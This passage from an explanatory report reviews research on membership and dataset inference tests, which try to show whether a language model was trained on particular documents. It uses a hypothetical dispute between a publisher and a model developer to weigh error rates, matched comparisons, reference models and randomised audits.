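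| Weights in tested model | AUC of LiRA after one pass |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA's AUC was better than guessing at every model size but never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size and could only suggest reasons for the uneven pattern, such as small differences between training runs. When they instead trained every size of model on the same 8.3 million documents, membership was easier to detect in the larger models.

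Repetition made a clear difference. After one pass over its full dataset, a model with 44 million weights gave an AUC of 0.620. Hayes and colleagues then trained the same design twice over half of the data, which kept the total number of tokens the same, and the AUC rose to 0.744. With ten passes, a model of 140 million weights went from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. (It started below the 0.683 in the table probably because this experiment used a very different learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights.)

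This improvement would be less useful to a verifier than it looks, because it came at thresholds where false alarms are common. A publisher making an accusation would want to avoid those thresholds. In the two-pass experiment, the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates didn't rise significantly after the second pass and was sometimes lower than after the first.

Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA scored highest for a model with 140 million weights and found that 713 were in its training data. Half of the full pool were in the training data, so even these extreme scores raised the odds of membership only from even to about 2.5 to 1.

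The result for a particular document can also depend on chance. Hayes and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, which change the order of the data, and found that LiRA correctly identified many members only about half the time. LiRA might therefore flag one of Harrow's novels in one run of Tarn's recipe and miss it in another, although both runs included it. Documents were generally easier to detect if they came late in training, were longer, or had more distinctive words.

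A model's failure to recite a text is very weak evidence that the text was absent from training, so Tarn can't adequately answer Harrow by showing that its model can't reproduce the novels. Hayes and colleagues found no relation between a document's LiRA score and the model's ability to recite it. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 top-scoring documents and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even the training document that was easiest to recite would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

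Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less computation could achieve in the same setting. That is reasonable for tests that also use the loss as evidence. It is harder to say how the limit applies to a model like Tarn's. If Tarn trained its seven billion weights on one trillion tokens, it used over 140 tokens per weight instead of 20. Duan and colleagues' checkpoints suggest that the extra data would make documents harder to detect, while Hayes and colleagues' experiment with a fixed dataset suggests that the larger model would make them easier to detect. Nobody has trained enough reference models at that size to find out which effect is stronger.

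### Matched benchmarks from open models

Researchers have since built test sets that avoid confusing a document's membership in the training data with its age. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that training data before and after a fixed point in a run comes from the same distribution. For a checkpoint saved at that point, documents already used are members and those still to come are non-members. Any open model with public data and saved checkpoints can therefore provide a matched test. Wang and colleagues tested about half a dozen published attacks this way on Pythia and OLMo models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights.

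Error rates from Pythia may not apply to Tarn's model. But if Tarn shuffled its data, recorded the order correctly and saved a checkpoint, an auditor of its attested run could use the same method to measure the error rates on Tarn's model.

OLMo-Detect uses OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the data from every stage of training. OLMo-Detect covers nine kinds of text from pretraining, post-training and mid-training, a stage between them that uses smaller amounts of higher-quality data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues looked for non-members from the same sources as the members, and rejected any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-token runs appeared in the training data. They then searched for a set of members that matched the non-members in number, total length, word use and, where available, date.

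For some sources, the developer had kept only text above a certain quality score. Randomly chosen rejects would have been lower in quality than the training text, so Shi, Xiang and colleagues chose members just above the cut-off and non-members just below it. As a final check, they trained a blind classifier on the words in each document. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text, so a test would have to use the model to do noticeably better than chance.

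They ran 18 tests on models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by both zlib and a much newer test that learns from labelled examples. Min-K% averaged 0.66, and Min-K%++, which was meant to improve on it, averaged only 0.56. The tests worked somewhat better on larger models up to 13 billion weights, but improved almost no further at 32 billion.

The overall figure also combines easy and hard material. On pretraining data alone, the best average for any test that needed no labelled examples was 0.61. Under the same assumption of normal curves, that means a true-positive rate of about 11% at a false-positive rate of 5%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2. A flag would move Harrow from even odds to a probability of 68%.

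Curated mathematics was much easier to detect than anything else. Tests with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with worked answers that was part of OLMo 2's mid-training data. The same tests averaged 0.57 on ordinary web pages about mathematics and 0.61 on questions and answers from a mathematics forum. The GSM8K result held for OLMo 3, a newer model family, where zlib reached an AUC of 1.00 (to two decimal places) on the largest model.

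Repetition doesn't seem to explain this. The general web pages in the test appeared an average of nine times in the training data but gave an AUC of only 0.62, while another curated set appeared an average of 1.5 times and gave 0.74. The tested models had also gone through post-training that included versions of GSM8K problems, which may have strengthened the traces. Whatever the cause, a test may have a good chance of showing that a model trained on a particular set of exam-style problems. That doesn't help Harrow much, and OLMo-Detect contains no novels.

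Training tests on labelled examples didn't solve the problem. The best such test averaged 0.68 when Shi, Xiang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of text, but only 0.61 when they trained it on the other eight kinds. An auditor who calibrated such a test on Tarn's medical journals would have little reason to trust it on fiction.

### Tests that change the model or look inside it

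A verifier who holds the weights can observe evidence beyond token probabilities, such as the model's internal calculations or its response to further training. The upper limit from LiRA doesn't cover this evidence, and four papers from 2026 report much higher scores using it. Whether those scores apply to pretraining claims depends on which kind of training the papers tested and how carefully they matched members with non-members.

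Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, give the model a question and its answer, then adjust the weights slightly in the direction that makes the answer less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. They expect this change to affect a memorised answer differently from a new one. They record the model's loss, its score for the answer and one summary of its internal state before and after the change, along with how far the internal state moved. A simple classifier combines these seven numbers.

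The AUC was between 0.90 and almost 1 on models from the Llama, Gemma and GPT-Neo families with about 1 to 4 billion weights. But Ranjan and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on the members to make them memorise the facts, so the result doesn't concern pretraining. The comparison was also uneven, because non-members were either facts from after the model's pretraining or questions paired with wrong answers. A model is likely to find a wrong answer less probable than a right one even if it never trained on either. Although the method is named for a small change to the weights, the AUC on one Llama model fell only from 0.96 to 0.95 when Ranjan and colleagues removed all the measurements taken after that change.

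Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, matched their data much more carefully. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. For each document, they averaged how strongly the router favoured each expert, and gave a classifier these averages along with the results of several tests based on token probabilities. They trained the classifier using other copies of the model that they had fine-tuned on similar data.

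Across three models and three kinds of text, the routing information raised the true-positive rate by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1%. Blind classifiers stayed near chance on the same documents, so a difference in the texts probably doesn't explain the gain. However, all the members were fine-tuning data, and in one case the tests already detected 87% of them without the routing information. These experiments don't show that a router would reveal a document seen once in pretraining.

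*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that covers pretraining data. The verifier gives a copy of the model the beginning of a document. The copy writes several continuations, and reinforcement learning rewards those that share words and phrases with the real ending. The reward also counts matches with the endings of other candidate documents, which limits how much the copy can learn about the right answer during the test. After a number of rounds, the verifier measures how closely new continuations resemble the real ending. Yin and colleagues expect documents from the training data to be easier to recover than new ones.

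Yin and colleagues' method scored lower when members and non-members were better matched. With later-dated arXiv papers as non-members, it reached an AUC of 0.924 on a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights. On the same set, plain loss reached 0.711 and Min-K%++ only 0.374, so Min-K%++ usually ranked non-members above members. These scores suggest that the two groups differed in more than membership. A harder set pairs versions of Wikipedia articles from different dates to reduce the shift over time. On that set, the method reached 0.606 on the Qwen2 model with 7 billion weights, against 0.506 for Min-K%++, but Yin and colleagues still had to infer membership from dates and an estimated cut-off for Qwen2's training data. The method probably finds some evidence that simpler tests miss, but its score on the better-matched data is close to the 0.61 from OLMo-Detect's pretraining sets.

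In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about pretraining. They record how a model processes a document at every layer, including how confident its predictions are, which earlier words it draws on, and how much its internal state changes from one layer to the next. For a Pythia model with one billion weights, this gives 2,085 numbers per document. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which patterns go with membership.

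Makhija and colleagues tested this on the benchmark that Duan and colleagues had released, which takes members and non-members from the two parts of the Pile. On Wikipedia articles, the AUC was 0.89 with the largest Pythia model they used, compared with 0.52 for plain loss. Scores on medical papers and forum discussions were also mostly above 0.7. If these figures reflected membership, an auditor with Tarn's weights could do far better than any earlier test of pretraining data suggests.

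There is reason to doubt that the method of Makhija and colleagues detects membership. They compared it with nine others, but their main comparison doesn't include a blind classifier, so it can't show whether the method's 2,085 measurements capture differences in the texts. They also ran the method on LLaMA, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Meta assembled LLaMA's training data separately, so which part of the Pile a document came from should have little effect on LLaMA's output. Yet the method scored 0.90 on the Wikipedia articles with LLaMA, higher than with any Pythia model, and its scores on the forum discussions and the GitHub code were also highest with LLaMA. A classifier that had learned to detect membership should have done worse on LLaMA.

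In one of their experiments, however, they changed about 15% of the words in copies of the documents, and the classifier recognised only 13% to 27% of the altered members. This would make sense if it responded to the exact wording the model had trained on. But the substitutions could also make the text less predictable to any model, even one that had never seen the original. Running the method on OLMo-Detect's matched documents, or on a model known to have trained on neither group, would help distinguish these explanations.

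## From one document to a whole collection

Most questions about training data concern more than one document. Harrow wants to know whether Tarn used its novels, and the hospital wants to know whether the model trained on the medical journals. Having many documents makes testing easier, because averaging their scores cancels much of the random variation between them and leaves any effect of training that they share. Dataset inference tests a whole collection in this way. It needs a second collection of similar text that the model did not train on, and choosing that text poorly has caused many of its failures.

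### How dataset inference works

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method from earlier work on classifiers to language models. It describes a dispute in which an author suspects a developer of training on their work and a trusted arbiter runs the test. The arbiter needs the model's loss on the chosen texts but not its weights.

1. The author supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set of similar text that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter splits each set at random into part A and part B.
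2. The arbiter calculates 52 membership scores for every text in part A. These include average loss, the zlib score, Min-K%, and comparisons with altered copies of the text and with reference models. Many of the 52 are slight variations on each other.
3. The arbiter labels the suspect texts 0 and the held-out texts 1, and fits a linear regression that predicts the label from the scores. This gives each score a weight.
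4. The arbiter uses those weights to combine the scores of each text in part B into a single number, then compares the averages of the two groups with a t-test.

t = (held-out average − suspect average) / standard error of the difference

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the averages are 0.48 for Harrow's published novels and 0.52 for its drafts, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in each group. A test on single texts would have an AUC of only 0.54. With 50 texts in each group, the standard error is 0.06, t is 0.67 and the p-value is about 0.25. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error falls to 0.013, t rises to 3.0 and the p-value is about 0.001.

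The arbiter learns new regression weights for each dispute because no single score worked on every kind of text. For example, scores based on altered copies helped on one collection of web pages but not on another, where perplexity was more useful. A regression with 52 weights will find some accidental difference between any two groups, so the arbiter fits the weights on part A and tests them on part B, where that difference is unlikely to recur. Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random splits and combined the p-values by a conservative rule, under which ten values of 0.01 combine to about 0.10.

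Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models, using the training and held-out parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each part, the p-value on the largest model was below 0.1 for all 20 sources, and often below 10⁻³⁰. More than half of the sources needed only about 100 texts. When they compared held-out text with other held-out text, no p-value fell below 0.1.

This last check was easier to pass than it looks because each group had only 500 texts, and small mismatches are harder to detect in smaller samples. The 0.1 threshold is also lenient. Even if the test works perfectly, up to one in ten innocent developers would fail it.

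### How evidence grows with the amount of text

Maini and colleagues reported p-values, which are hard to compare with the AUCs of single-document tests. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) therefore measured AUC for texts of increasing size. They cut long documents into "paragraphs" of up to 2,048 tokens, combined ten scores for each paragraph, and compared the results with those for known non-members. They learned how to weight the ten scores from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. An outsider rarely has known members, but an auditor of Tarn's run could take some from the declared data, if that part of the declaration is true.

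The table gives their AUCs for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights.

| Amount of text | arXiv papers | Hacker News discussions | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| One paragraph | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One document | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 500 documents | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

(Elsewhere Puerto and colleagues give 0.56 for a paragraph of an arXiv paper.)

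A small improvement on single paragraphs made a large difference to collections. The AUC for collections was between 0.50 and 0.65 when the paragraph AUC was 0.51, and between 0.6 and 0.9 when it was 0.53. Pooling did not help when the paragraph AUC was below about 0.51. Even with 500 documents, the AUC was only 0.50 for GitHub code and 0.55 for court opinions and general web pages.

These gains are smaller than simple theory predicts. If the errors in the paragraph scores were independent and normally distributed, a paragraph AUC of 0.53 would give an AUC very close to 1 for 500 arXiv papers, each about seven paragraphs long. One likely reason is that paragraphs from the same paper share a subject and style, so their errors don't cancel as well as those of unrelated texts.

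The figures for collections are also uncertain. The Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers, too few for many separate collections of 500, so Puerto and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping collections from the same pool. Any accidental difference between the member and non-member pools therefore affects every collection. On Hacker News, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.34 across five repetitions, so the average of 0.71 is almost meaningless.

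### Finding a fair comparison

Pooling reduces random error but does not remove a systematic difference between the two sets. In the example with Harrow's drafts, a gap of 0.04 gives a p-value of about 0.001 with 1,000 texts per group, whatever caused the gap. Harrow's editors presumably improved the published versions, so the gap could come from the editing even if Tarn never used those versions.

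Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested the original procedure on what should have been an easy case. They shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and trained a small Pythia model for one pass on 450 of them. They then ran the procedure on posts the model had never seen, using other unseen posts as the held-out set. In all five versions of the experiment, the procedure wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the posts being tested, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

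The two sets were so alike that a classifier trained only on their text could barely distinguish them, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. But each post had its own subject, and Zhao and colleagues took several passages from each. The difference between the sets generally grew as the number of passages per post rose from 5 to 25. A thousand passages from 50 posts contain much less independent evidence than a thousand separate posts, and the t-test doesn't allow for this. Harrow would have the same problem if it cut 20 novels into thousands of pages and treated each page as a separate document.

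Ready-made comparisons can fail too. Benchmarks, the sets of questions that researchers use to measure a model's abilities, often come with a training part and a test part that could serve as the suspect set and held-out set, but the two parts can differ in difficulty or in how their creators assembled them. When Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested dataset inference on OLMo 2 in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, it correctly detected that the model had trained on the training part of GSM8K at all three model sizes they tried. But it also flagged the training parts of MMLU, a set of exam questions, and DROP, a reading test, neither of which OLMo 2 had trained on.

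With well-matched samples of 2,000 documents from the Pile, the same procedure gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. All four errors were missed web pages. The method therefore works fairly well when the samples are well matched, but the p-value does not show whether they are. Zhao and colleagues point out that a dishonest author could supply a mismatched held-out set to accuse an innocent developer.

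### Generating the missing text

When no suitable held-out text exists, a tester can try to generate some. Zhao and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts, but a classifier could distinguish the paraphrases from the originals almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were far more common in the paraphrases.

Their final method trains a generator on the author's own writing. They cut the suspect documents into sequences of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model on some of them. For each remaining sequence, the generator writes a new ending from the first part. The real endings become the suspect set, and the generated ones the held-out set. Because both endings continue the same opening, they match closely in subject and position, and the classifier's AUC fell to 0.52.

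The blog experiment showed that even a difference this small can cause a false alarm, so Zhao and colleagues added a correction. They train one classifier to distinguish real endings from generated ones using only the text, and a second using the text and the tested model's membership scores. If the model did not train on the suspect texts, the second classifier should do no better than the first. They compute the p-value by testing whether the second does better.

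On the blog posts, the corrected method gave a p-value of 0.01 for the members and 0.13 for the non-members. On 16 sources from the Pile, the p-values for members were all 0.04 or lower. Zhao and colleagues write that the values for non-members were all above 0.1, but their results include four between 0.06 and 0.09. Their threshold of 0.05 produced no false alarms, but the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used would have produced four in 16.

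Zarzecki and colleagues had much less success with this method, getting the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases on Pythia with 2,000 documents per source. The text-only classifier could easily detect the generated endings, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. The number of right answers rose to 23 when they used text released by Zhao and colleagues, whose generators were trained on nearly all of each source. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that the method needs far more text than a typical benchmark contains. Length may also explain part of the difference, because their own generator wrote 128-token endings and Zhao and colleagues had found that quality was better in short sequences.

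Besides this method and the original one, a third measures whether showing the model other examples from a collection makes it less confident. Across all three, 201 of 335 results were correct. Generated text might help Harrow if it has a large catalogue, but a small publisher would probably not have enough writing to train a good generator.

### An experiment with random assignment

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, chose at random which documents a model would train on, so they didn't have to search for comparison texts. They used the one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 50 billion. The institute released the checkpoints from before and after mid-training, the mid-training data, and the random seed that fixes the order of that data.

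Banaei and colleagues started from the same checkpoint as the institute's original run and repeated the whole stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with their own documents. They used the model from the original run as a reference, which they call the twin.

The new documents were mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia articles and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Banaei and colleagues arranged them in 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and difficulty for the starting model. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document appeared once and was new to the model. To check that the documents were new, the researchers searched the model's earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156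 candidates.

For each document, they calculated the gain, the difference in mean log-probability between the new model and the twin. They then subtracted the left-out document's gain from that of its partner, the member, to allow for any change that affected both. The average result was +0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, so one exposure made each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The member had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, so there is little doubt that a single exposure leaves a trace.

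Finding that trace in one document was much harder. The table compares the twin with references that a real tester might have. The retrained reference is another of the institute's runs, trained on the same data in a different order, and the published checkpoint is the model before mid-training. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to test a collection.

| Reference | AUC for one document | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Pairs needed |
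|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Retrained | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (plain loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |

Even with the twin, a flag on one document has a likelihood ratio of only 3.8. The gains varied so much between documents that many non-members scored higher than typical members. The same threshold also applied to every kind of text, and the non-member arXiv papers had unusually high scores, which raised the threshold for everything else.

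A separate threshold for each kind of text caught 16.5% of members overall. It caught 52.0% of the StackExchange posts, which are short and follow familiar patterns, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random noise raised the overall figure to 31.4%. Both improvements require known non-members from the same kind of text.

The matching also affected the tests that use no reference. None of them had an AUC above 0.57, and Min-K%++ (0.559) did slightly better than Min-K% (0.527). Shi and colleagues had found Min-K% clearly ahead in OLMo-Detect. They had matched their documents by quality, date and vocabulary but not by difficulty, which may explain some of Min-K%'s lead.

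### Why 13 pairs can be enough

The effect within each pair had a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the expected effect for one pair is smaller than the noise. Averaging n pairs leaves the mean unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n. With 13 pairs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.0086, and the expected effect is about 2.6 times as large.

A tester can calculate in advance how many pairs are needed. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. For a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%,

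number of pairs = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

where d is the mean effect divided by its standard deviation, and the two constants come from the normal curve. With the twin, d is 0.71 and the formula gives 12.3, which rounds up to 13. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their real data, the test detected training 81% of the time. With the retrained reference, d is 0.68. With the published checkpoint, it is only about 0.27, so the number of pairs rises to 87.

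The retrained reference did nearly as well as the twin because changing the order of the data had little effect. But that reference was trained on exactly the right data. An auditor who rebuilt Tarn's training set from a false declaration would get a less suitable reference and might need many more pairs.

At 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and would raise the probability that Tarn used the collection to 94% if Harrow began at even odds. A negative result has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, and would lower the probability to 17%. A negative result on the collection supports Tarn's claim of exclusion far more than a negative result on one novel, provided the tester has shown that the test had enough power.

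The test's power depends on how much of the collection the developer used. If Tarn trained on only a tenth of Harrow's novels, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and the test would need about 100 times as many pairs, or more than 1,200, for the same power. A negative result with 13 pairs would then be almost no evidence that Tarn had left every novel out.

*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) presents *PRISM*, a test designed to show that a model did not train on a collection. PRISM scores every document with Min-K%++ under the tested model and a second model, then measures how closely the two rankings agree. If the tested model did not train on the collection, both rankings should mostly reflect the difficulty of the text and therefore be similar. The paper reports reliable results without held-out documents. However, one exposure in the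 OLMo 2 experiment changed the average log-probability by only about 0.02, which is probably small compared with the differences in difficulty between documents. The rankings might therefore agree closely even if the model had seen every document once.

### When unseen documents change too

Documents left out of the training data also became more probable. The new model's log-probability on unseen arXiv papers was 0.0421 nats per token higher than the twin's, which is more than the 0.0232 that separated arXiv members from their partners. The increase was smaller for unseen Wikipedia articles (0.0107) and StackExchange posts (0.0066).

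ArXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text, so the model had probably become better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Banaei and colleagues can't rule out that small software and hardware differences between the two runs contributed. But those differences would not obviously favour arXiv, and two of the institute's own runs showed almost no average difference on unseen text.

This general improvement can easily mislead a test of a collection. Banaei and colleagues took 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen and compared them with unseen StackExchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. More papers would have made the wrong answer more certain, because averaging doesn't shrink the difference between the two kinds of text.

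Comparing its novels with web pages would be useless to Harrow, and comparing them with out-of-copyright books would be little better, because training on other publishers' modern novels could also raise the scores of Harrow's novels. Harrow needs to compare its novels with modern novels of similar style, length and difficulty that Tarn did not use in training.

Harrow can't safely use Tarn's record to choose comparison novels if it doubts that record. Suppose Harrow chooses novels from another publisher because they don't appear in the declared data, but Tarn secretly used both catalogues. The two groups would then show similar gains, and the test could miss the use of Harrow's novels. Unpublished novels would avoid this risk but might differ in other ways.

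The format of the text also affects the result. In a smaller exploratory comparison, Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX source of scientific papers (the marked-up text used to typeset them) and tested text extracted from the PDF versions. The effect was only about 35% as large, with a wide margin of error. If Harrow's files differ from Tarn's in layout or conversion, the test may need many more novels than the figures above suggest.

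Harrow also cannot easily make up for a small catalogue by testing more of each book. For arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added only 0.003. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between papers. Puerto and colleagues improved their AUC by combining paragraphs within a paper, but they had no reference model and started from much weaker evidence.

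### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Repeated documents were much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Exposures | Average effect, nats per token | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

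The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because each level had only about 100 pairs and one or two unseen papers determined the threshold. Even so, a single-document test starts to catch most members somewhere between four and eight exposures. A popular novel that appears on many websites could reach that number even if a developer trains on its data only once, unless the developer removes duplicates.

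At the end of training, documents inserted early had almost the same effect as those inserted late, even though the model had forgotten more of the early ones. Banaei and colleagues found this by measuring every document's effect at checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, the effect reached 0.0843 nats per token and then fell to 21% of that. For documents inserted after update 20,000, it reached only 0.0217, but 82% of it remained at the end.

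Both groups finished at about 0.018. The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, so early documents changed the weights more, but their influence had longer to fade. These two effects almost cancelled out in this run, but they might not with a different learning-rate schedule. That may be one reason Hayes and colleagues found late documents easier to detect in their models. The true peaks were probably higher than the measured ones, because the first measurement came almost 500 updates after the exposure on average. The percentages may therefore understate how much the model forgot.

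Post-training did not remove the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put both the new model and the twin through the institute's full recipe. The first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, reduced the average effect to 70% of its earlier size. The effect was back to 90% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and was 89% after reinforcement learning.

The surviving evidence was noisier, however. The AUC for one document fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and d fell from 0.71 to 0.55, so the formula above gives a requirement of 21 pairs instead of 13. The effects in individual pairs before post-training correlated at only 0.32 with those afterwards, so a document with a clear trace before post-training might have a faint one afterwards.

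These results also depend on a reference that went through the same post-training. If Tarn releases only its finished chatbot, a tester with a reference for only the pretrained model would measure the effects of post-training along with those of the documents.

### When members are rare

Precision fell sharply as members became rarer in the pool. With the twin as reference and a false-positive rate of 1%, the precision for single documents was:

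- 79% if half the pool were members
- 17% if 5% were members
- 0.8% if 0.2% were members, which is close to the share of training chunks that Banaei and colleagues had replaced

They also tried to compile lists of members with at most about 5% of the entries wrong. Using the unadjusted difference from the twin, they could not name any documents even when half the pool were members. Adjusting for each document's noise let them name 54 of the 4,832 members in such a pool, but almost none when members made up 5% or less. Making a separate list for each kind of text let them name 1,265 documents when half the pool were members, but only five when 5% were.

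Tests of collections have the same weakness. Suppose a regulator tests the catalogues of 1,000 publishers and Tarn used ten of them. At 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test would flag eight catalogues that Tarn used and about 50 that it didn't. The regulator would need a much lower false-positive rate, and therefore more matched documents from each publisher, before a flag could support an accusation.

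### How far the OLMo 2 results apply

The experiment used one model with a billion weights and covered only its mid-training stage, which was little more than 1% as long as its pretraining. Banaei and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The effect of a document that Tarn used early in pretraining would have far longer to fade, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain. Tarn's model is also seven times larger, which might make the effect stronger.

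Parts of the design probably made detection easier. Every inserted document began at the start of a 4,096-token window, and the researchers later scored it in the same windows. In ordinary training, a document may begin anywhere in a window, after unrelated text. The researchers also knew exactly which documents had been left out of training, and had matched them with the inserted ones before training began.

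The test could also have been harder because Banaei and colleagues inserted all the documents in a single run, so changes caused by thousands of other documents added to the variation between scores. They chose the comparison with a reference as their main measure in advance, but added the collection tests and several other analyses afterwards, so the figure of 13 pairs needs confirmation on other models. The figure also assumes documents like theirs. Of the 4,832 pairs, nearly half were arXiv papers, 1,000 were StackExchange posts, and none were novels, so Harrow would have to measure d on comparable fiction before deciding how many books to test.

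## Tests with a known false-positive rate

The false-positive rates of membership inference and dataset inference are only as reliable as the comparison texts and reference models used to estimate them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem has no general solution for large commercial models. It also describes tests that avoid the problem, mostly by relying on a random choice that someone made before training.

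### Why a membership test is not proof

Zhang and colleagues consider the owner of a text who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on it. The owner must show that the evidence would be unlikely if the developer had not trained on the text. To make this precise, they imagine that the developer collects a dataset containing the text, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the text before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test flags the text as training data when the developer has removed it.

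The false-positive rate is a probability over training runs. To measure it, a text's owner would have to train many models on the developer's dataset without that text. But the owner doesn't know what else is in the dataset or exactly how the developer trained the model, and couldn't afford the computing anyway.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example of how this can fail. Suppose that half of all models that never trained on a certain text give it a loss of 0, and the other half give it a loss of 1. All of these models give every other unseen text a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would give a false positive for half of these models, but the text's owner would measure a false-positive rate of zero on other unseen texts. Real models are less extreme, though Hayes and colleagues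 found that a document's result can change with the random seed.

Choosing better comparison texts doesn't fully solve the problem. An owner could compare texts published just before the developer's cut-off date with texts published just after it. The two sets should be similar, but this method can only test texts from a short period. If the developer collected the source a year before the cut-off, none of the tested texts would be in the training data, even if many older ones were.

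Maini and colleagues suggested using unpublished drafts for comparison, but these have a different problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages. A fair comparison would need a model trained on a web where everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

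Zhang and colleagues apply their conclusion to every membership inference test, including future ones, but the conclusion is only about proof. A flag from a carefully matched test can still be a reason to investigate, although nobody can state the test's error rate with confidence, and the developer can always reply that the comparison was unfair.

### What an attested run can repair

The argument assumes that the developer keeps its data and methods secret. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests as sound in laboratory work, where researchers control the data and can repeat the training. They don't discuss attestation, but by their reasoning an auditor of an attested run might be in a similar position.

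Tarn claims that it trained without Harrow's novels, and Harrow wants to reject the hypothesis that Tarn carried out exactly the run in its record. An auditor with the declared files and the training program could repeat that run with new random seeds and see how the resulting models score the novels. If the record is true, Tarn's model is just one more product of the same process, so with m repeats, the chance that it gives the novels the highest score is 1/(m + 1). One repeat therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.5, and a p-value of 0.05 takes 19 repeats, which few auditors could pay for.

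A low p-value would also be evidence against the record as a whole, but it wouldn't show that Tarn used the novels. Tarn might have trained on reviews of them, or on other modern fiction, that it didn't declare. Either would contradict the claim that the record is complete but leave Harrow's complaint unresolved.

Claims of inclusion have a much easier fix. Before training starts, the auditor could pair some similar medical articles and flip a coin to decide which article in each pair Tarn may use, much as Banaei and colleagues did in their OLMo 2 experiment. If Tarn trained on none of these articles, its model cannot depend on the coin flips, so the chosen article should score higher in about half the pairs. With 20 pairs, the chance that it scores higher in 15 or more is about 2%.

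The 2% false-positive rate does not depend on how well the auditor matched the pairs, because a fair coin is equally likely to select either article. Poor matching adds noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The effects of publication don't bias the test either, because both articles were already public when the auditor flipped the coin.

The repair doesn't extend to Harrow, since nobody flipped a coin over its novels.

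### Canaries and the rank test

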